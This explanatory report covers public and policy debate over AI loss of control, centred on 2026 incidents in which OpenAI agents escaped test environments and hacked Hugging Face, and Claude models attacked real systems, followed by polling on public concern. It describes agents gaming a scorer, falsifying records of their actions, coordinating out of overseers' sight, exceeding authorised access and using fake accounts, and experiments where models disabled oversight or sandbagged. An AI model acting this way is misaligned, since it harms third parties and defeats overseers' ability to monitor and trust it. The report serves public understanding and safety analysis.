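# How warnings of AI catastrophe and loss of control reach lawmakers, religious leaders and the public

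## What is being claimed when people warn of losing control of AI?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This wording follows *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Some researchers, company employees and campaigners warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that this could cause mass death or even human extinction. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing, long before machines could hold a conversation. Since 2023, those giving the warning have pressed it on legislatures, churches, trade unions and voters.

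One of the best-known warnings is a single sentence, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and published on 30 May 2023. It calls on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to a preamble that appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. An announcement that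 day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that extreme risk would become more acceptable to discuss in public.

The sentence gives no mechanism, probability or date, and it does not mention loss of control. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reported an email in which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "numerous pathways" to disaster, including the use of AI to create bioweapons. People who feared that terrorists would misuse AI could therefore sign alongside people who feared the AI itself. Leaving out the mechanism probably made signatures easier to collect, but it also gave the public a conclusion without the argument for it.

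### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems, up to and including extinction. Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. Permanently losing any say in our own future would be existential even if everybody survived. Advocates often conflate the two. *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years and perhaps lead to permanent human disempowerment. Far more has to go wrong for permanent disempowerment than for a catastrophe, and a listener may accept one claim without the other.

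An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools and little supervision. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent can book it if it has a browser, a password and a payment card. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, however, the US administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the term may mean different things in a presidential order and a campaigner's leaflet. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with what the people responsible for it intended. The word "goal" need not imply a mind or feelings here, any more than it does when a chess program pursues checkmate.

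Experts do not agree on how bad things must get before "loss of control" applies. The UN panel's definition sets no minimum damage or duration. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reserves the phrase for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that escaped its restrictions for two weeks before engineers shut it down might meet the UN definition but would not meet the report's. (Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies are less independent than their separate mandates suggest.) The difference matters because the phrase is entering law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53 and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but find that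 policymakers still lack an agreed definition they can use.

### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building systems that match or outperform people across most intellectual work. Progress has been fast. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. The companies' goal and this trend are both documented, but the claim that the trend will lead to superintelligence is an extrapolation. Still, cautious judgements in this field have quickly become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet work on their own for long because they lost track of longer tasks. By August, OpenAI described its own models as "powerful, persistent, and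 collaborative enough" to find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient.

Training could give an AI system unintended goals. Engineers build modern AI systems by setting up a process that repeatedly adjusts the system until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully predict what it will do afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. In "goal misspecification", the score poorly measures what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. In "goal misgeneralisation", the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved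 the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

These results are solid, but the failure with the misplaced coin was harmless. People who warn of losing control extrapolate that training much stronger systems on long, open-ended work will give them broad, lasting goals. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* says in lay terms that a system trained on success will come to "want" success at its current task, favour the kinds of action that worked before, and seek capabilities that make it more successful in general. This is a conjecture about what training does inside a system. It fits the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test restrictions and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but those events do not prove it.

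The argument is that a system with such a goal would resist correction, even without a survival instinct, because correction could keep it from achieving the goal. Suppose a company sets an agent to make a piece of software pass as many tests as possible, and halfway through an engineer decides to switch the agent off. Once off, the agent cannot get any more tests to pass, so anything that delays the engineer or keeps her from noticing a problem serves the goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

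Experiments can test whether a real system would find and take such actions, and Bengio and colleagues review several in which models did. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when experimenters told them that high scores would bring restrictions. The reviewers add that such behaviour has mostly been rudimentary, and that the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught. An instruction like "at all costs" also encourages such behaviour. Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that there is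 no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. No system is known to have permanently resisted people who were trying to stop it, so the claim that one could is still an extrapolation.

The last step concerns competition, which gives companies an incentive to hurry. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders, with legal liability unclear. It is hard to establish how much testing this incentive has displaced, and there is some evidence on the other side, since 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it used to be, because models now often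 recognise when they are being tested.

Bengio, speaking for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that people could lose control of an AI system when its goal is misaligned, it is able to act on that goal, and its environment leaves it room to do so. Of these conditions, people without technical training have most influence over the environment, which depends on decisions such as whether an agent may operate a power grid or open accounts with a cloud-computing firm. Experts who find the worst outcomes implausible argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. No experiment tests how a misbehaving agent might go on to cause human extinction, so both sides have to rely on reasoning for that part of their case. The panel's brief on the 2026 incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing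 Human Control*, does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

### Other dangers that go by the same name

Audiences often confuse loss of control with deliberate misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. People who give the warnings sometimes encourage this. Bengio said at the release of the *Preliminary Report* that science could not rule out a catastrophe from AI, whether the system acted alone or in the hands of "malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two risks need different safeguards. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents may hinder a terrorist, but it does little about an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. The risks overlap only when someone deliberately sets an AI system to escape human control, which Bengio and colleagues consider possible but cannot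 put a likelihood on.

Concentration of power is closer to the opposite problem, in which AI does exactly what its few owners want. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, and it warns that concentration in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". A complete technical solution to misalignment would leave this danger in place and might make it worse, since a government with perfectly obedient AI needs fewer people to go along with its plans.

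People can also lose control of AI without a rogue system or malicious people, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer do without the system. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. The evidence so far comes from studies of individuals. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to take its decisions back, and the reviewers call effects on that scale "highly speculative".

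Many people hear the warning differently. To a worker whose employer has brought in AI without asking anyone, "we are losing control of AI" describes the present: companies and governments decide, and the worker has no say. The evidence for how common this reading is remains anecdotal, and comes mostly from people who have raised the subject with voters. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a scholarly version of the argument in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the UN panel treats the OpenAI breach chiefly as a failure of the model, when in their view corporate oversight failed. They argue that talk of "loss of control" turns corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery and pushes aside corporate liability law, which already exists and works. A trade unionist who wants a say over the company and an AI researcher who wants an off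 switch that works may thus agree that AI is out of control and agree on little else.

### Deciding on testimony

Groups with no technical staff will decide much of what happens next. Voters choose the legislators who make the law, churches can tell many people that something is wrong and expect them to listen, and unions and charities can bring members and money to a cause. Hardly any of these groups can examine a "frontier" model, the industry's term for its most capable systems. Most countries cannot either, including many advanced economies, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Hiring experts would solve only part of the problem, because developers withhold much of the relevant evidence for commercial reasons.

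They must therefore rely on what others tell them, often before there is firm evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. Witnesses also disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing booklet for US policymakers, describes three camps. One regards AI as largely hype, another takes superintelligence seriously, and the third expects a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades. Witnesses put different dangers first depending on their camp, often without saying so.

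The booklet suggests questions to put to anyone who proposes a policy. Is the actor a person or the AI system itself? Is the worry an accident, misuse or loss of control? What evidence supports it, what evidence would change the proposer's mind, and will that evidence arrive before it is too late to act? The federation also has partners with a stake in the matter, since it wrote a longer companion report with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk. But the questions require no knowledge of how a model works, so a bishop or a backbench legislator can ask them all, though they will still have to decide whether to believe the answers.

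## What did the 2026 Hugging Face incident show, and why do people read it differently?

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence that AI agents might escape human control came from experiments researchers had designed to look for it. In July, without being told to, agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A UN panel, critics of the AI industry and computer-security specialists have since given different explanations of the break-in, which suggest different culprits and remedies.

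### From a stray note to a break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone and offline. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the service became an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alert in early July did not know the message board existed. They had the service rebuilt, which unintentionally wiped the board, and OpenAI resumed testing.

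On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". A new message board appeared that evening. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

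The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and collected credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also used four accounts on four other online services. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. This is a serious breach for a software company, but far less serious than mass deaths.

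No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify a flag obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the record, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

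Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read it. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. A few agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined also showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some small falsification that had worked. The stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer rather than a person.

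Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and two days later the company said that the agents were its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used more dramatic words than OpenAI's announcement had. Few details were available for the next five weeks. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions while others in the industry pressed for details. Hugging Face published a 23-page report before the end of July, as Fortune noted, but OpenAI's full report and the outside investigation came out only on 26 August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure of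 roughly 700 agents with the one or two attackers that people had previously assumed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

The outside investigators took no payment and had access to over a thousand unredacted records, but they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that they marked any important removal. The public has only OpenAI's account of the training runs in May and June, where the behaviour started.

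### The UN panel's reading

The UN's scientific panel had published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, a week before the main attack began. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. UN News' *‘The science is here’* quoted the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, as saying that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The incident gave the panel a specific example to support its general warning, and the panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief.

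The brief came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered for a UN General Assembly where AI would be in dispute. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said that the three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the ability to act on it and room to do so) had come together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory." In the incident, the misaligned goal was to get a passing score by any route, which was not what OpenAI wanted from its test. The agents were able to act on that goal because they could find previously unknown security flaws and pool what they learned. OpenAI gave them room to do so by running them without most of its usual safeguards.

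The panel's "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It considers it more serious that the way companies now train agents can leave them with goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel also said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but this incident is not enough evidence for that claim, because several of the safeguards in question were switched off.

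The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much more careful about the worst outcomes. It reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available", a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote and criticise. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also did not accept that uncertainty about it is a reason to feel safe. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, but it did not recommend a policy.

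Bengio's contrast between a real system and a laboratory needs some qualification. Hugging Face's servers were real, but the agents came from a test designed to provoke hacking. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions it has in ChatGPT. An ordinary ChatGPT user was therefore unlikely to see this behaviour. But companies run their newest and least understood models in internal testing, and they do so every day. Nobody set up this test to produce an escape, as researchers do in experiments on loss of control.

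Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. For several days OpenAI did not constrain its agents because it did not know what they were doing. Once it knew, it could stop them, and its account does not describe any agent resisting shutdown.

### Blaming the company

Tucker and colleagues object even to the panel's choice of case. They argue that by picking an incident about agents for its first brief, the panel assumed the problem was peculiar to agents, when the cause may have been a familiar kind of poor design and oversight. They deny that the system failed in any technical sense. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, closes off the legitimate ways to reach it and does not enforce the rules, it should expect them to take a harmful shortcut. The 198 tasks that no model had solved fit this description well.

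Their second complaint is about the panel's language. The panel included a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply a humanlike mind, but Tucker and colleagues find that it didn't keep to this. It likened the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning, a term from human psychology, and wrote that, for the good of the group, agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. It also wrote that "agent activity" had caused an OpenAI service to fail, which leaves out any company's role in the failure.

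Salvaggio (2026) made a related criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet come forward, so he was writing about the panel's July report, not the incident. He compares official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act also left the phrase out, but kept the idea that somebody designs the system to act with some autonomy. The panel's own definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers, which Salvaggio calls the myth of "the system from nowhere".

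Salvaggio's example is flattery, which the panel described as a habit chatbots had developed. He says companies strengthened the habit by training their models on human feedback, and executives then released the models. He wants the panel to follow climate scientists, who state every year that human activity causes global warming. He also regards warnings about extinction as free advertising, because they make the product sound powerful.

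The wording matters because a legislator who hears that agents attacked a company will probably ask how to restrain agents, while one who hears that OpenAI's test attacked a company may ask who is going to pay. Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that an agent's written reasoning shows only which words were plausible given its training and the text before it. By OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, its current monitors, which read that reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the reasoning is evidence about what the system will do, whether or not the system has a mind.

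Tucker and colleagues think the liability law they favour would justify action without relying on a disputed story about catastrophe. The panel had discussed tort law, under which an injured party can sue for compensation, and saw difficulties in proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. These difficulties look manageable in Hugging Face's case, where the victim is known and OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own, but they are much greater for a catastrophe. No company could pay for mass deaths, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. If smaller accidents come first, making companies pay for them could still reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

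### Blaming the locks

In September, Hall put the question to computer security professionals in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He would not predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looks much harder to work on than security. But he argued that if the immediate danger is that agents touch systems they should not, the place to start is better security, because it is the more attainable fix.

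Several details in OpenAI's account support him. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on this test. The agents got into Hugging Face partly by using credentials left exposed on the public internet. The warning signs seen in May did not reach the people who needed them.

Other facts fit this view less well. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents, but they got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that when 10,000 agents coordinate, "you will figure out a way". Defenders have refined their methods against human attackers, who are fewer and have to sleep. The attacker was also the company's own product, working on an exam, whereas in an ordinary break-in it is an outsider who means harm. Good security might have contained it, but the security specialists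 do not explain why it attacked.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew another lesson, that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and requires giving defenders broad access to AI. His company exists to share AI models openly, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his staff did use open models to investigate the intrusion.

### Anthropic changes its account

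OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude's test instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside contractor had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

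Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that its targets were part of a simulation. The company was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described an operational failure and two alignment failures. On 9 September, the company withdrew its July explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

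The company had reached this view by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and editing the evidence in front of it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The most recent model also went on attacking in most of its reruns, which weakened the earlier encouraging result about it. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Tucker and colleagues would approve of that caution, but here it removed the innocent explanation and made the model look worse.

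Another case involved no misconfiguration, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one episode in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

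Newer Claude models behave better. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may recognise when they are being tested, in which case the improvement could disappear outside tests.

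Anthropic still maintains that the four incidents in its own testing would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. It also stresses that the behaviour was narrow, with no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's account moved in the same direction as Anthropic's. In July it described an "unprecedented cyber incident" whose main lesson was that safety and security must keep pace with capability, and by late August it was listing four patterns of misalignment. Both companies had good reason to prefer blaming faulty settings, but they moved away from that explanation as they learned more, which counts in favour of the misalignment reading. Tucker and colleagues, however, think companies present failures of testing and oversight as startling behaviour by a machine because it makes the machine seem impressive. It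 is difficult to tell a damaging admission from a flattering one from the company's statement alone, which is why METR's independent investigation of the Anthropic incidents, agreed in September, matters.

### What each reading predicts

Monitoring and isolation would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but weak security alone doesn't easily explain why models behaved similarly behind a barrier at OpenAI, over an accidentally open connection at Anthropic and over a deliberately open one in the British test. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The security explanation leads to the remedies that are quickest to adopt: sealed test environments, live monitoring and clear rules about who can stop a run. But when Anthropic tried new monitors that read Claude's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident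 because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The misalignment reading predicts that agents will notice a limit and cross it anyway, and that changing their training will change how readily they do so. Many of OpenAI's agents did notice the limits. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, which is close to what the theoretical argument about loss of control predicts.

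Anthropic came close to testing the effect of training directly. It deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating could earn a good score. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before the training. The best evidence on the other side is the hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured, which suggests that a model's surroundings can override most of any tendency it has learned. People who accept the misalignment reading want changes to training and independent investigation of serious incidents, and some want slower development. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

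If corporate conduct was to blame, there should be evidence that people could have known of the risk and went ahead anyway, and there is some. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May. Anthropic admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them, and that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of the exercises then in use. None of this establishes that either company knowingly accepted the risk of a break-in, and OpenAI's published account points more clearly to poor communication than to a decision to take that risk. A court or regulator with the power to demand internal documents could find out more than METR did in six days, which is an argument for liability whatever one thinks about extinction.

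The three readings are mostly compatible as explanations of what happened at Hugging Face. The attack might not have happened if the models had not cheated, if they had been unable to get out of the test environment, or if the company had noticed the signs. Tucker and colleagues describe much the same mechanism as the safety researchers they criticise, who would call it a badly specified goal. The main disagreement is about whether safeguards such as isolation and lawsuits will keep working as agents become more capable. Someone who thinks they will has little reason to fear the worst, and the incident cannot prove that person wrong, because people did manage to stop the agents. A legislature could require sealed test environments, incident reports and compensation for victims without settling this question. Halting the development of more capable models would be much harder to justify without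 settling it, because the case for a halt depends on the belief that such safeguards will eventually fail.

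## How worried is the public, and what do the polls measure?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face break-in. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

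People who want AI to slow down may have quite different worries. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. A campaigner who cites the 64% as evidence that people fear losing control of AI is probably counting many who, like Theusch, worry mainly about jobs.

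Small differences in wording can also change a result like this. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five American surveys from 2026 that word the question differently. It leaves out polls whose respondents volunteered, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while the Pew Research Center, which recruits people at random, found 3%.

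In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on which answers the pollsters offered. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and offered no middle answer. In that poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

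In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This goes a little further than the answers do, because Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person may be very concerned about something she thinks improbable, as many airline passengers are about crashing.

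### Agreeing with a warning and worrying about it

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) had noticed this problem three years earlier in a YouGov poll, which found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. It pointed out that those people could have meant that the outcome was probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it made them anxious. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 US adults separate questions about likelihood and worry. It adjusted the results to match the population, but it recruited the respondents from Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, so its figures are less reliable than Pew's.

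Most respondents (72%) said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In YouGov's poll, which set no time limit, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, perhaps because some were thinking of the distant future. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

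A few weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample about it, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. If the 59% and the 72% both held for the whole population, at least 31% of Americans agreed with the statement while hardly worrying about AI. Somebody can want governments to watch for asteroids without worrying about them, so the 59% is poor evidence of public alarm.

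People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two views are compatible, but quoting only one figure gives a lopsided picture.

Few voters treat AI as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, so most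 of the 6% apparently had other reasons for caring about it.

AI looks far more important when pollsters ask about it by name than when they ask voters for their top two issues, because voters can be extremely concerned about many issues at once. In March, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb.

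The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is still too strong. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may dwell more on harms such as losing a job because they can picture and prepare for them. Some may also be embarrassed to sound alarmed. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share of respondents who had said so themselves. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether people were hiding some of their own belief or overestimating everybody else's.

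Wording matters just as much in questions about probability. By mid-September 2026 about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A person who puts the chance at one in ten could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also deny that extinction is likely, so the result does not show that belief in extinction had more than doubled since The Argument's poll.

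People who fear for humanity do not necessarily fear a loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many people fear both this and human misuse of AI. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

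Rethink Priorities later asked another sample to explain their answers to the Center for AI Safety's statement, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed. Of these, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Some 9% were confident that people would stay in control, in some cases because they believed that a machine can do only what someone has programmed it to do. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. (A comment could count under more than one heading.)

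The most common objection may reflect the statement's wording more than doubts about the danger. Someone who considers nuclear war a much bigger threat than AI has a reason to reject a statement that puts the two side by side, even if she would vote for strict regulation of AI. The objection that AI is not a threat yet also assumes there will still be time to act once the threat is plain, but people seldom said so. The belief that machines only follow instructions looks weaker since the Hugging Face incident, though confidence that people can stop a misbehaving system has held up better.

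Among younger people, 43% said that other problems came first, compared with 28% of older people. Rethink Priorities had not predicted this difference but found it while looking for patterns in the data, so it needs checking in a larger sample.

All these explanations may be rationalisations. People often don't know directly what caused a belief, and when a researcher asks for a reason, they give one that sounds sensible. A man might reject the statement in a second because it reminds him of a film, and then write that climate change is more urgent. He would not be lying, but persuading him that society can deal with both problems would not change his opinion. Even a real reason may be one of several that would each be enough on its own. To find out which objections actually keep people from agreeing, researchers need to run an experiment in which they answer an objection and then measure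 whether opinions change.

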